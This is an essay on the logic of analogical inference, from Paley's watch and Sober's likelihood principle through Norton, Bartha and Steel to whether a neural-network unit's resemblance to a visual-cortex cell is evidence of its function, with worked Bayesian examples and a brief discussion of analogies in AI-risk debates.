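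### Paley's watch

William Paley, an English clergyman, began his *Natural Theology* (1802) by imagining a walk across a heath. If he hit his foot on a stone and someone asked how it came to be there, he might answer that it had always been there. He thought he could not say that of a watch, because its parts fit together for a purpose and it must therefore have had a maker. He argued that the same was true of the eye, and of animals and plants generally.

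Most readers have taken this for an argument from analogy, in which organisms resemble watches and so probably have a maker too. Read that way, it is subject to Hume's rule that the conclusion weakens as the likeness does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* lists some of the differences Hume had in mind, such as the ability of living things, unlike machines, to sustain themselves. Hume also suggested, perhaps half in jest, that the universe is more like an organism than a machine.

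Sober replies that Paley never needed the likeness. On his reading, Paley compares two explanations of the watch, and then separately compares two explanations of the organism:

P(the watch's parts suit it to telling the time | a designer made it) ≫ P(the same | chance produced it)

P(the organism's parts suit it to staying alive | a designer made it) ≫ P(the same | chance produced it)

Here P(O | H) is the probability of observing O if H is true, and ≫ means "is much greater than". The watch illustrates the reasoning but does not appear in the comparison about the organism. Differences between watches and organisms, such as the fact that only organisms breed, do not change either comparison.

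Paley's text fits this reading fairly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he spends two chapters on the watch before discussing living things, far more than he would need just to establish that watches have makers. It classes his argument as deductive, with a premise that unguided nature cannot produce things of this sort. That version doesn't depend on likeness either, but Darwin made its premise very hard to defend. Sober's version needs only the weaker claim that intricate, useful parts are much less probable by chance than by design.

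### The likelihood principle

The general rule behind Sober's reading is the likelihood principle:

O favours H₁ over H₂ if and only if P(O | H₁) > P(O | H₂)

The likelihood ratio, P(O | H₁) / P(O | H₂), measures how strongly O favours H₁ over H₂. A ratio of 1 means O favours neither hypothesis, even if O is striking.

It is easy to confuse P(O | H) with P(H | O), the probability that the hypothesis is true given the observation. In Sober's example, if gremlins were bowling in the attic, a noise up there would be very probable, so the gremlin hypothesis has a high likelihood given the noise, but that is not enough reason to believe it. The likelihood ratio also compares only the hypotheses that someone has thought of. Paley compared design with chance. Natural selection makes intricate, useful parts far more probable than chance does, so once Darwin had proposed it, having a higher likelihood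 than chance gave design little support.

### The designer's goals

Sober also thinks that the design argument fails, but for a reason unrelated to likeness. If a designer made the human eye, the probability that it would have its particular features depends on what the designer wanted and was able to do. Those features would be certain if the designer wanted eyes just like ours and had the skill to make them, but they might be very improbable if the designer had other plans. Without independent evidence about the designer's goals and abilities, the design hypothesis doesn't assign a probability to any particular feature.

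Assuming a designer who wanted eyes like ours would not give design an advantage over chance, because a defender of chance could likewise assume that chance took exactly the course that leads to eyes. This difficulty does not arise with the watch, because we know a good deal about people, including what they like to make and what tools they have.

Sober applies the same standard to critics of design. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the panda's "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone that it uses to strip bamboo, is too clumsy to be the work of a sensible designer. That argument also assumes we know what the designer would have wanted.

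Boudry and Leuridan, in *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2011), object that Sober's restriction is too strict because it would rule out clearly valid everyday reasoning. They think the design hypothesis can be tested, and that it fails because it conflicts with the evidence. They may well be right that people often infer a maker's goals from the same object they are trying to explain. A walker who finds pebbles in a neat spiral on a beach can tell that somebody wanted to make a spiral, without any other evidence about that person. Still, the walker knows that people in general enjoy making patterns, and Sober could count that as independent evidence. The dispute matters less for a trained network, because we have plenty of independent evidence about the process that made it.

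### Machines with an unknown purpose

Sober does not require us to know exactly what a maker had in mind. Archaeologists sometimes recognise an object as a tool without any idea what it was used for. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who worked as an aircraft engineer during the Second World War, told a similar story about captured German machines. They had clearly been made for some purpose, but nobody knew what it was.

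The claim that a machine has some purpose is true if any one of many particular purposes is the right one, so it is at least as probable as each of them. Carefully fitted metal parts are very improbable if the machine has no purpose, and quite probable if it is a device for aiming guns, coding messages or testing fuel. The parts are therefore strong evidence that the machine has some purpose, but they barely help to identify which one. Narrowing the list would require an observation that is more probable under some purposes than others, such as a socket that fits a known type of gun.

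A researcher who looks at the weights of an edge unit is in much the same position. A tidy pattern of positive weights beside negative ones is unlikely to have arisen by accident, so training probably shaped the unit to do something. But the pattern alone doesn't show whether that function involves outlines, textures or crates.

### What training makes probable

For a network, the training process takes the place of Paley's designer, and we know far more about it than about the designer. We know the architecture (the layers and connections the programmers chose), the training data, and the objective, which is the loss that gradient descent reduces. Whether the trained system pursues that objective as its own goal is a separate question. To meet Sober's requirement in practice, we have to ask, for each function the unit might have, how probable the architecture, data and objective make a unit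 like the one we found.

The architecture explains some of the matches between the edge unit and the brain cell. A unit in an early convolutional layer computes its response from a small patch of the picture because the programmers built it to. It would do so whether it served shape, texture or nothing at all, so this similarity has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence to the table.

The data make edge units probable in general. In most photographs, neighbouring points have similar brightness except where one thing ends and another begins, so a unit that detects these boundaries provides useful information about nearly everything in the picture. In the fruit network's photographs, that included the slats of the crates.

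An image classifier's training objective scores only the final label, so gradient descent will strengthen any connection that helps with the label, whether it uses outlines, grain or background. Edge units are therefore roughly what one should expect under several accounts of how the network works, and finding one does little to decide between them. If the firm had trained the network on plain black silhouettes, with no texture and no crates, the outline would be nearly the only clue left. An edge unit would then very probably have something to do with shape, even though its likeness to a brain cell might be exactly the same as in the original network.

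Nobody can calculate these probabilities from the architecture, data and objective alone. But unlike Paley, who could not rerun the creation of the eye, a researcher with enough computing time can train a network again, change the data and count how often a certain kind of unit appears.

### Norton's facts of analogy

Norton starts from the failure of general rules for analogy. George Joyce, in a 1936 logic textbook, required a causal connection between the known likeness and the inferred property, much as Hesse did later. Norton thinks this rule still permits too many inferences. Astronomers inferred seas on the moon from hollows that resemble sea beds, and canals on Mars from lines that resemble canals. Physicists knew that sound and water waves need a medium, and inferred that light waves need one too. Each conclusion was false, even though there was a causal connection in the source.

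He doubts that a better rule would help. Each addition handles some counterexamples, but new ones arise, so the rules grow longer and the hard part still depends on intuition. In his view, every good argument from analogy has its own *fact of analogy*, a particular truth that covers both systems and that people have to discover by investigation.

His clearest example is Galileo's argument of 1610 that the moon has mountains. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points appear in the dark part of the waxing moon, ahead of the advancing edge of the sunlight. They grew, and after a while they joined the bright part. On the earth, the rising sun lights the peaks of mountains while the plains are still dark. It looks like a standard argument from likeness, but Norton argues that the work is done by one fact, that the moving dark patches are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. The rest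 is geometry. A ray that just grazes the moon at the edge of the sunlight travels on in a straight line and strikes the peak. If r is the moon's radius and d is the distance from that edge to the peak, the height of the peak is

h = √(r² + d²) − r

Galileo found that the tallest mountain on the moon was about four miles high, which is close to modern figures. He did not need to use the earth as his analogue. Norton remarks that a person's head turning towards a lantern would serve as well, since the light reaches the tip of the nose before the rest of it.

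The risk in the argument is in accepting that the patches are shadows. They move just as shadows do, but something else might have moved in the same way. Galileo himself suspected that a layer of dense vapour around the moon affects our view of it, and he had to assume that this layer wasn't producing the bright points as a kind of mirage.

Engineers treat one of their own analogies as a formula to test. A hot gas flowing through a tube loses momentum to the walls by friction, and it also loses heat to them. The Reynolds analogy, named after the engineer Osborne Reynolds, treats the two processes as working in the same way. In its modern form it is the equation

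f / 8 = St

where f measures the friction and St measures the transfer of heat. It would be very useful if it were always true, because friction is easy to measure and heat transfer is not. A researcher who hopes to infer a unit's role from its responses is likewise trying to get from something easy to measure to something difficult. Measurements showed that the equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow and wrong for liquids, and for any fluid in smooth flow. Nobody found this out by comparing a list of similarities with a list of differences.

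An analogy can also be good for one conclusion and bad for another. In the 1930s, physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. A drop has an energy proportional to its surface area, so they gave the nucleus a similar energy, proportional to A^(2/3), where A is the number of protons and neutrons. In their treatise on nuclear physics, John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the likenesses but suspected that the analogy was superficial, because particles in a nucleus obey quantum mechanics while molecules in a drop behave more or less classically. When they checked the model's predictions, they found it poor for the energies of excited nuclei but good for fission. It implies that a nucleus with Z protons becomes unstable to fission when Z²/A reaches about 42. Uranium-238, at a little under 36, is close enough to this limit to split fairly easily.

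For the edge unit, a suitable fact of analogy would be that later stages in both systems combine aligned edges, and that both systems rely on the result to recognise objects. Anyone who knew this about the network would not need the comparison with the visual cortex, much as Galileo could have done without the comparison with the earth. But this is roughly what the researcher was hoping to learn from the analogy.

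### Bartha's reply

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, makes this complaint about a whole class of cases. He agrees that there is no universal rule, and that Norton is right about Galileo, who already had good reason to believe that the patches were shadows. But often researchers are still hoping to establish the fact of analogy, and until they do, they need some way to decide which analogies are worth pursuing.

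One of Bartha's examples is the light that hydrogen gives off, which contains only certain frequencies. In the nineteenth century, George Stokes and Johnstone Stoney suggested that the cause might be something like the vibration of a tuning fork or a string. If so, the frequencies should be in whole-number ratios. Stokes and Stoney had no evidence, apart from the analogy, that atoms behave like tuning forks. The idea turned out to be wrong, but Bartha thinks it was reasonable to look for the ratios.

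Another of his examples concerns rock art. The San people of southern Africa have used certain motifs in recent times to symbolise religious ideas and hallucinations. Archaeologists have inferred that similar images made by ancestors of the San 3,000 years ago had a similar purpose, and have even extended the inference to European cave art from 20,000 years ago or more. It is hard to say what fact would cover all these cases. "Humans use certain motifs for religious ideas and hallucinations" is much too broad to support a conclusion about a particular cave. Under Norton's theory, the archaeologist has to find the right fact, but the theory doesn't help her find it. With Bartha's own model, she can at least start by asking whether the two cases share some feature that mattered in the source, and whether the target is known to lack any such feature.

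Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, replies that he never set out to describe how scientists search. He wants to explain what makes an inference from analogy good, and his answer is a true fact of analogy. The scientist need not be able to state that fact, just as people reason validly every day without being able to name a rule of logic. Without such a fact, the inference is a fallacy. Stoney's inference therefore had no warrant, because the frequencies of hydrogen come from quantum jumps, and Norton accepts this result. He also concedes that guidelines like Bartha's could be quite useful in practice.

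So they disagree less than it first appears. Norton's answer has an awkward consequence, though. Suppose two researchers have identical evidence about two edge units, and each infers that their unit helps with shape. The first unit turns out to feed an outline detector, and the second a grass detector. By Norton's standard, the first inference was good and the second was a fallacy, although neither researcher could have known which was which. That may be a fair way to judge the inferences, but it doesn't help the engineer, who has to decide before anyone has traced the connections.

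Another worry is that we usually learn the facts of analogy through further inferences, which on Norton's theory need further facts. In the epilog to *The Material Theory of Induction*, he admits that this threatens something like a regress and that he has to address it. Norton (2026) still maintains that background facts warrant inductive inferences. For a network, the regress needn't matter much in practice. A researcher can trace where the weights out of the edge unit go, and the main thing she has to assume is that the pictures she tests are typical.

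### The edge unit in numbers

Likelihoods offer a way to reason about the fact of analogy before anyone knows whether it is true. All the numbers in this example are invented. Let H be the claim that the edge unit contributes to recognising objects by their shape, and let E be the observation that its responses match those of an edge cell in the visual cortex. Suppose that H has a probability of 0.2 before the researcher checks for the match. If H is true, she expects a match with probability 0.9. If H is false, she still expects one with probability 0.6, because edges are useful for so many other things. Bayes' theorem then gives

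P(H | E) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

Among a thousand such units, 200 would contribute to shape, and 180 of these would match the brain cell. Of the 800 that don't contribute to shape, 480 would also match. H is therefore false for most of the matching units. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the match raises the researcher's probability for H only from 0.2 to 0.27.

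Now suppose that units without the function hardly ever match, so that the 0.6 falls to 0.05:

P(H | E) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82

The ratio is now 18. The unit resembles the brain cell as much as before, and the only change is how often a unit that plays no part in processing shape would show the same resemblance.

The figure of 0.6 is an average over the rivals to H. Suppose there are two rivals, one that the unit serves texture and the other that it does nothing useful, and each starts at 0.4. If a texture unit would match with probability 0.9 and a useless one with probability 0.3, the average is 0.6. After the match, the probabilities are about 0.27 for shape, 0.55 for texture and 0.18 for nothing useful. The researcher has learned about as much as the people who examined the German machines. The probability that the unit does something useful has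 risen from 0.6 to 0.82, but texture is still twice as probable as shape, as it was at the start.

Sober would be uneasy about the starting probability of 0.2. He prefers to report only the likelihood ratio when a starting probability has no objective basis, and for most units in most networks there isn't much of one. The starting probability makes a large difference to the result. If only one unit in fifty contributed to shape, even a match with a ratio of 18 would raise the probability to only about 0.27.

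### When a match is weak evidence

Most weak analogies are weak because rival hypotheses predict the same match, as the texture hypothesis does for the edge unit. More matches of the same kind will not help. A researcher would learn more from pictures for which the hypotheses predict different results. She could switch the unit off and test the network on line drawings, which have outlines but almost no texture, and on close-up photographs of grass and cloth. If the unit helps the network recognize shape, the network should do worse mainly on the drawings.

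A match is also weak evidence if untrained networks show it. A unit's random starting weights are almost never perfectly balanced, so it will usually respond a little more to one orientation than to others. If the test is only that a unit responds most strongly to edges of one orientation, nearly every unit will pass before training. A stricter test, such as a strong response to one orientation and almost none to the rest, would exclude many of these. With either test, the researcher can count how many units pass in untrained copies of the network. If 30% of untrained units pass and 33% of trained ones do, a pass is hardly evidence that training shaped the unit. The unit might still have a causal role, because later layers can learn to use an accidental preference, but its resemblance to a product of evolution and visual experience would be a coincidence.

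How the researcher came by the match can matter as much as the match does. Sober borrows an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, about someone who catches fish in a lake and finds that they are all longer than ten inches. This seems to favour the hypothesis that the lake contains no small fish, until we learn that the net has ten-inch holes. The same catch was then certain whatever the lake contained, and the ratio is 1. Similarly, suppose that a researcher compares a unit with fifty known kinds of brain cell, and that an accidental match with each has a probability of 0.05. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one accidental match is

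1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

If she reports only the kind that matched, her readers will think the evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 18, when the fact that something matched has a ratio barely above 1.

When we search many units for a match with one kind of cell, chosen in advance, most of the matches can still be genuine. In the favourable version of the invented example, a search of all thousand units finds 180 matches that contribute to shape and 40 that don't, so 82% are genuine. The search would mislead someone who took the existence of a few matches as evidence about the whole network, since 40 would turn up by accident anyway.

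People can also choose the source of an analogy because it gives the answer they want. Engineers have long used filters that respond to edges of one orientation to tell textures apart, and the edge unit resembles those filters at least as closely as it resembles a brain cell. Someone who expects the network to use shape will probably think of the visual cortex, someone who expects it to use texture will probably think of the filters, and both will find a good match. A reader who sees only one of these comparisons can't tell that the other would have fit just as well.

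Finally, several similarities may have one cause, and then it is a mistake to count them separately. The edge unit responds strongly to vertical edges, less to slanted ones and hardly at all to horizontal ones, and the same is true of some brain cells. In the unit, a single small grid of weights produces all three responses. When there are two observations, the combined likelihood ratio is

[P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not-H)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, not-H)]

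If E₁ already makes E₂ practically certain whether or not H is true, the factor for E₂ is 1 and E₂ adds no support for H. Suppose each of the three responses would have a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own. If they were independent both given H and given not-H, the ratios would multiply to 27 and raise the probability of H from 0.2 to about 0.87. If all three follow from the same grid of weights, the combined ratio is still 3 and the probability rises only to about 0.43.

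## The view that analogy suggests hypotheses but cannot justify them

Since a match can easily come from something other than a shared function, a researcher might decide not to count matches as evidence. She would still use the visual cortex to choose which units to test first, but would then rely only on the tests. Many people think that analogies in general are a good source of guesses and can make a guess worth testing, but never make it more probable.

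Mathematics offers the best support for this view. Mathematicians often guess by analogy, and this does no harm because a proof comes afterwards. For example, a square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter, which suggests that a cube has the largest volume of any rectangular box with the same surface area. Once someone has proved the claim about cubes, it no longer matters that the idea came from squares.

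### Birds, abacuses and earthworms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and its dangers, applied this view to AI in two 2008 essays. He compared reasoning from resemblance to the Law of Similarity, a principle of magic by which pouring water on the ground is supposed to bring rain. An alchemist who covers lead with a lemon glaze makes it yellow like gold, but does not turn it into gold. Inventors built machines with flapping wings in imitation of birds, but the machines failed to fly.

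Yudkowsky's main point was that resemblance to a working system doesn't explain why a design works. A computer chip can add because its makers understood addition well enough to prove that transistors connected in a certain way would do it. The beads of solder on a circuit board look a little like the beads of an abacus, but the chip would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. The Wright brothers could likewise have told someone who had never seen a bird that a moving wing pushes air downwards, which holds the aircraft up. By Yudkowsky's test, anyone who expects a machine to be intelligent should be able to explain why without mentioning the brain.

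Yudkowsky was thinking of people who expected a neural network to be intelligent because it was massively parallel, like the human brain. He asked why they did not compare it with an earthworm's brain, which also has neurons that work in parallel. That comparison is just as good, and it suggests a machine about as clever as an earthworm. The objection is strong and requires hardly any knowledge of networks. Clever and stupid animals both have parallel neurons, so a network's parallelism is hardly a reason to expect it to be clever. Yudkowsky suggested that brains may owe their abilities to the long selection that shaped their design, and that neurons may just be the material evolution had available.

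He also argued that even a very close resemblance guarantees little. Two runs of a program with the same rules and data must give the same output, but if a single bit of the data changes, the two outputs may have nothing in common. That is true, but a close resemblance can still make similar behavior likely. For example, changing one weight out of five million in an image network will probably leave nearly all its labels unchanged.

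One reader of the essays defended resemblance by appealing to simplicity. Suppose X has a hundred properties and Y shares the only one we have checked. The hypothesis that Y has all hundred is simpler than any particular mixture of having some and lacking others, so perhaps it should be more probable than any one mixture. But the other ninety-nine properties can turn out in 2⁹⁹ ways, only one of which is a complete match, and the combined probability of the rest may easily be higher. At best, the argument supports testing the complete match first, which someone who uses analogies only to suggest hypotheses would happily do.

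The economist Robin Hanson objected that a similarity one person finds superficial may look causal to someone who has the concepts to see it. Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He would trust a second log to get him across a river if the first one had, and he agreed that things alike in some ways are often alike in others. But he thought that by the time we can rely on such a similarity, we generally have some idea of what is happening inside and why the similarity holds.

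### The dispute over neural networks

Today's language models are neural networks, and people still disagree about whether the essays were a mistake. In 2023 Quintin Pope, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend), cited them as a confident dismissal of an approach that later worked. Yudkowsky had imagined someone announcing that intelligence would emerge from a brain-like network, and then nothing happening. He had also written that nobody should expect a network to think unless it was as similar to human brains as they are to one another. This claim is much stronger than the point about the abacus. Language models are nowhere near that similar to a brain, yet they do much of what the claim seemed to rule out.

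Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he rejected only the inference from resemblance. Someone can consistently think that a conclusion is true and that most people who believe it have bad reasons. They add that language models get their abilities from training on a huge amount of text, which is hard to predict without many different skills, and not from looking like a brain. A network of the same design trained only on chess would not have those abilities.

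His critics answer that other things he wrote in 2008 are harder to excuse. He listed large neural networks among the ways people convince themselves they can build an AI without understanding intelligence, and he argued that it is hard to build a flying machine without a concept of lift. But the Montgolfier brothers built a working balloon while believing that smoke, rather than hot air, made it rise.

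There is some support for both readings, but the logical point holds on either. A bad argument for a conclusion leaves it as probable as it was before. Yudkowsky's mistake, if he made one, was to treat the conclusion as improbable. The people who were optimistic about networks because of the brain were right about what networks would be able to do, which is some evidence for reasoning by analogy. But an inference about the edge unit concerns how a network does something, and two systems can do the same thing in different ways, as an aeroplane flies without flapping.

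The Wright brothers relied on birds more than Yudkowsky's example suggests. They got the idea of steering by twisting the wings largely from watching birds, then tested it on a kite and gliders before using it in a powered machine. Their practice therefore fits the view quite well, even though the example doesn't.

### Analogies in arguments about AI risk

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, objected in 2024 to how people use analogies to argue about its dangers, comparing AI to an alien species, an engineered virus or a sorcerer's apprentice. He thinks these comparisons give listeners the false impression that anyone has a detailed and credible model of how future systems will behave.

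Barnett also thinks people choose the comparisons for the picture they evoke. His example comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, who relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asks why the animal should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever, which people also raise from infancy. He accepts that the chimpanzee illustrates how a carefully raised system could turn out to be dangerous, but he doesn't think it shows how likely that is. This is much the same objection as the one about the earthworm.

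Barnett would replace analogies with detailed arguments about the systems themselves. One reader replied that Barnett's own expectations, which he describes as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, also depend on judging that future systems will resemble present ones. Someone who offers an analogy at least makes the comparison explicit. This reply seems fair, although other people can check a detailed argument step by step, which is hard to do with an analogy to chimpanzees.

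Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's own book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it offers vague theoretical arguments, illustrated by long parables and analogies, where readers would expect evidence. They were answering critics who think their work is dangerous, so they are hardly neutral. A parable that only illustrates an argument does no harm if the argument is sound without it. Readers can apply Yudkowsky's 2008 test by leaving out the parable and checking whether the remaining argument is sound.

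### Two clocks

The objection also has a formal version. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine how neuroscientists use networks as models of the brain. A typical researcher finds that activity in a network correlates with human behaviour or brain scans, and concludes that the brain works in a similar way. They reconstruct the reasoning like this:

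1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do (P → Q).
2. The model correlates with these data (P).
3. Therefore the model does what humans do (Q).

The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone would accept the first premise after thinking about it. The sensible premise is the reverse, Q → P, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. But inferring Q from Q → P and P is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

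They take researchers' reactions to failures as a sign that researchers do not really believe P → Q. An engineer can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that no person would notice, and a network will label it a gibbon. By P → Q, a network that fails to do what humans do cannot correlate with the human data either. Nobody draws that conclusion, and researchers usually say that the network needs better training or a more human-like design.

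Similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look identical from the outside, although one is clockwork and the other is digital. Both show the time, and the clockwork one needs winding. If we inferred from their shared behaviour that they work the same way, we would wrongly conclude that the digital clock needs winding too.

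The objection that this inference affirms the consequent is correct as a point about deduction, but it is weaker than it first appears. Scientists reason the same way when they trust a theory more because its prediction came true. Guest and Martin note that inference to the best explanation also has this form, and they say that they don't advocate judging inductive arguments by deductive rules. The objection still has force because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior (multiple realizability). How much that matters depends on how probable the match would be if the mechanisms were different. For example, two clocks showing the same time are no evidence of matching insides, because any working clock shows the time.

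Other matches between clocks would be better evidence. The time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is its length and g is the strength of gravity. A steel rod lengthens by about twelve millionths for each degree Celsius, so a clock with a steel pendulum loses about half a second a day for every degree that the room warms up. Suppose that a sealed clock loses five seconds a day when the room is ten degrees warmer and gains five when it is ten degrees colder. It very probably contains a pendulum, although nobody has opened it, because a digital clock would be unlikely to make those particular errors.

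Guest and Martin are mostly concerned with inferences from a network to the brain, while the researcher with the edge unit infers from the brain to a network. The same objection applies in both directions: if two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, nobody can infer either one from the other. Inferring from the brain has a further problem, because an analogy is supposed to start from the better-understood system. The brain may not be that system, since Guest and Martin stress that neuroscientists do not yet know or agree on what its mechanisms are. But an inference about a network is also much easier to check. A researcher can switch off the same unit in a network a thousand times in an afternoon and restore it perfectly each time, which nobody can do with cells in a human brain.

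Multiple realizability helps someone interested only in function when the function is that of a whole system, but not when it is that of a part. The two clocks both show the time, although their mechanisms differ. Suppose that each also has a small knob on the back. The knobs look alike and turn in the same way, but one winds a spring and the other sets an alarm. The causal role of a knob depends on the mechanism behind it, and so does the causal role of an edge unit.

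### The extrapolator's circle

Yudkowsky's remark that we can generally rely on a likeness only once we know why it holds raises an awkward question about what the analogy is then for. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science, and calls it the *extrapolator's circle*. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks had used an argument of this kind in the 1990s against relying on animal experiments. It runs as follows:

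1. To infer that the target shares some property of the source, we need to know that the two are alike in the respects that matter to that property.
2. To know that, we need to know how the relevant mechanism works in the target.
3. But if we knew how it works in the target, we could tell directly whether the target has the property, and we would not need the source.

Steel replies that the second step requires more than is necessary. We can work out the mechanism in the source, use what we already know to identify the stages where the two systems are likely to differ, and compare only those stages.

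One of his examples is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by moulds that grow on crops such as peanuts. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, so it matters which animal is the better guide to people. Enzymes in the liver convert the poison into a reactive compound that can damage DNA, and other enzymes make that compound harmless. Mice are much better than rats at this second step. Researchers can study the step in human liver tissue without exposing anyone to the poison, and they have found that human livers are more like those of rats. Counting overall resemblances would not have shown which animal is the better guide, because rats and mice are about equally like us.

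Steel also points out that if any difference at the early stages would have to show up at a later one, we need only compare the later one. The amount of poison that ends up attached to DNA, for example, reflects everything that happened to the poison beforehand. Comparing only that stage works only if the poison cannot cause cancer by a route that bypasses it.

For the edge unit, any difference from the cortex is likely to arise where later units combine edges, since they might assemble outlines or just add up texture. The researcher could compare only that stage with the cortex. She could miss other routes, though, because many image networks have connections that skip layers, and these could carry information about edges to the output without passing through the units she examined. She also has less to go on than a toxicologist, who knows where mammals tend to differ because biologists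 have compared many of them in detail.

Steel's reply therefore works well for toxicology, where experiments on the target are forbidden and comparing one stage takes little work. In a network, comparing the one doubtful stage is most of the work of finding out what a single unit does, so the analogy saves little work. It could save a lot for someone studying a million units, if it reliably identified which stage to check in each.

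### Black holes in the laboratory

Physicists and philosophers have argued about a similar circle in a case where nobody can examine the target at all. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole should give off faint radiation, with temperature

T = ħc³ / (8πGMk)

where M is the mass of the black hole and the other letters are constants of nature. For a black hole as heavy as the sun, T is about sixty billionths of a degree above absolute zero. The radiation left over from the early universe is far warmer than that and would drown it out.

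In 1981 William Unruh noticed that sound in a flowing fluid obeys equations of the same form as light near a black hole. Where the fluid moves faster than sound, no sound can travel back upstream, just as no light can escape from a black hole. Hawking's reasoning implies that the boundary of that region should radiate faint sound. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported observing this sound in an extremely cold gas.

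Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argue that experiments like this can be evidence that real black holes radiate. They don't think matching equations would be enough, because Hawking's calculation involves waves so short that nobody knows whether the theory still applies to them. The fluid equations are known to fail at very short distances, because a fluid is made of atoms. But there are theoretical arguments that the radiation does not depend on these small-scale details in fluids or in black holes. If those arguments are right, an observation in a fluid is evidence about black holes.

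Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich reply that this begs the question. An experiment on a fluid can confirm that the fluid behaves as the equations predict. But nobody has been able to check whether black holes obey the same equations, and treating fluids and black holes as two cases of one phenomenon assumes that they do.

Some invented numbers may make the disagreement clearer. Let R be the claim that the radiation is insensitive to small-scale details in fluids and black holes alike, and give it a probability of 0.5. If R is true, each system radiates with probability 0.9, and if R is false, each does so with probability 0.2. Before the experiment, the probability that black holes radiate is 0.55. When the fluid radiates, the probability of R rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and the probability that black holes radiate becomes

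0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 ≈ 0.77

But suppose someone thinks that insensitivity in fluids and insensitivity in black holes have no bearing on each other. For that person, the probability for black holes stays at 0.55 whatever the fluid does. The fluid experiment cannot show whether this person or someone who links the two is right. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich are right that the link needs support of its own. Still, it seems too strong to conclude that these experiments cannot confirm anything about black holes, because the theoretical arguments for the link may deserve some weight without being certain. With networks, at least, researchers can test the link by examining the target's internals directly.

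### From a match to a mechanism

If the researcher accepts that the edge unit's resemblance to a brain cell is only a reason to investigate, she needs to know what further evidence would be enough. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose principles for inferring how a network works from observations inside it, and they illustrate most of these principles with results from both brains and networks.

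She would first need to show that the network uses the information the unit carries. When a person looks at an object, researchers can read its category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorize it. Language models can also encode grammatical properties irrelevant to their training task, and a probe's accuracy in detecting a property is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. She could test whether the network relies on the unit's information by using an intervention like the one on the Othello model.

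Even then, she might have shown only that the unit has some effect. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a brain region in zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence the region, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they destroy it permanently, the song eventually recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits further along, which made the region look more essential than it was. Ablating an attention head in a language model can instead make the head look less essential than it is, because later parts of the model sometimes make up for some of the loss.

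To infer a part's role from an effect, Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly what operation the part is supposed to perform and working out what should change, what should not, and where. If the edge unit helps to build outlines, switching it off should weaken later units that respond to long vertical contours and have little effect on those that respond to horizontal ones. That pattern would be much better evidence than a general fall in accuracy, which would follow from losing almost any useful unit.

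Researchers can discover some roles only by intervening on several parts together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region on each side of its brain becomes active. If experimenters briefly silence one side, its activity soon returns to the pattern it would have had. If they silence both, the activity does not recover before the mouse has to move. Each side can apparently restore the other, which experimenters could not have learned by silencing only one side.

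The finding should also hold when researchers use a different method. Researchers often test a part by replacing its activity with activity from a run on a different input, and the result can depend on how they altered the input and measured the outcome. Another common method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to break activity into features. If researchers retrain it from different random starting values, individual features may change, even though the features as a set still cover much the same patterns of activity. A striking match between a brain cell and one of these features might therefore disappear when someone repeats the analysis.

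Changing the model can show that the researcher was describing the network at the wrong level. In some language models, circuits keep roughly the same procedure as training continues and the models get larger, but different components come to carry it out. A claim about the procedure would therefore hold across models where a claim about a particular unit would not. Hu and colleagues accordingly treat even the choice to study single units as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can decode the details of a task from the combined activity of many cells, even after excluding every cell that responds selectively on its own. If a network recognized outlines through the combined activity of many units, the edge unit might match its brain cell perfectly and still be the wrong thing to study.

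Hu and colleagues themselves argue partly by analogy. They think research on image networks has followed a similar path to neuroscience, from selective single units to the activity of whole populations, and they take their principles from neuroscience. Neuroscientists' past mistakes suggested where to look, and experiments then revealed many of the same mistakes in research on networks, so the paper does not rely on networks resembling brains to justify the principles.

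## What happens when a function inferred from resemblance can be checked

If somebody later finds out what a part does, we can count how often its resemblance to a known part misled people. Biologists have done most of this counting. They know the sequences of millions of proteins but can test only a tiny fraction in the laboratory. For the rest, they usually find a similar protein with a known function and copy its label. Experiments have since tested some of those labels.

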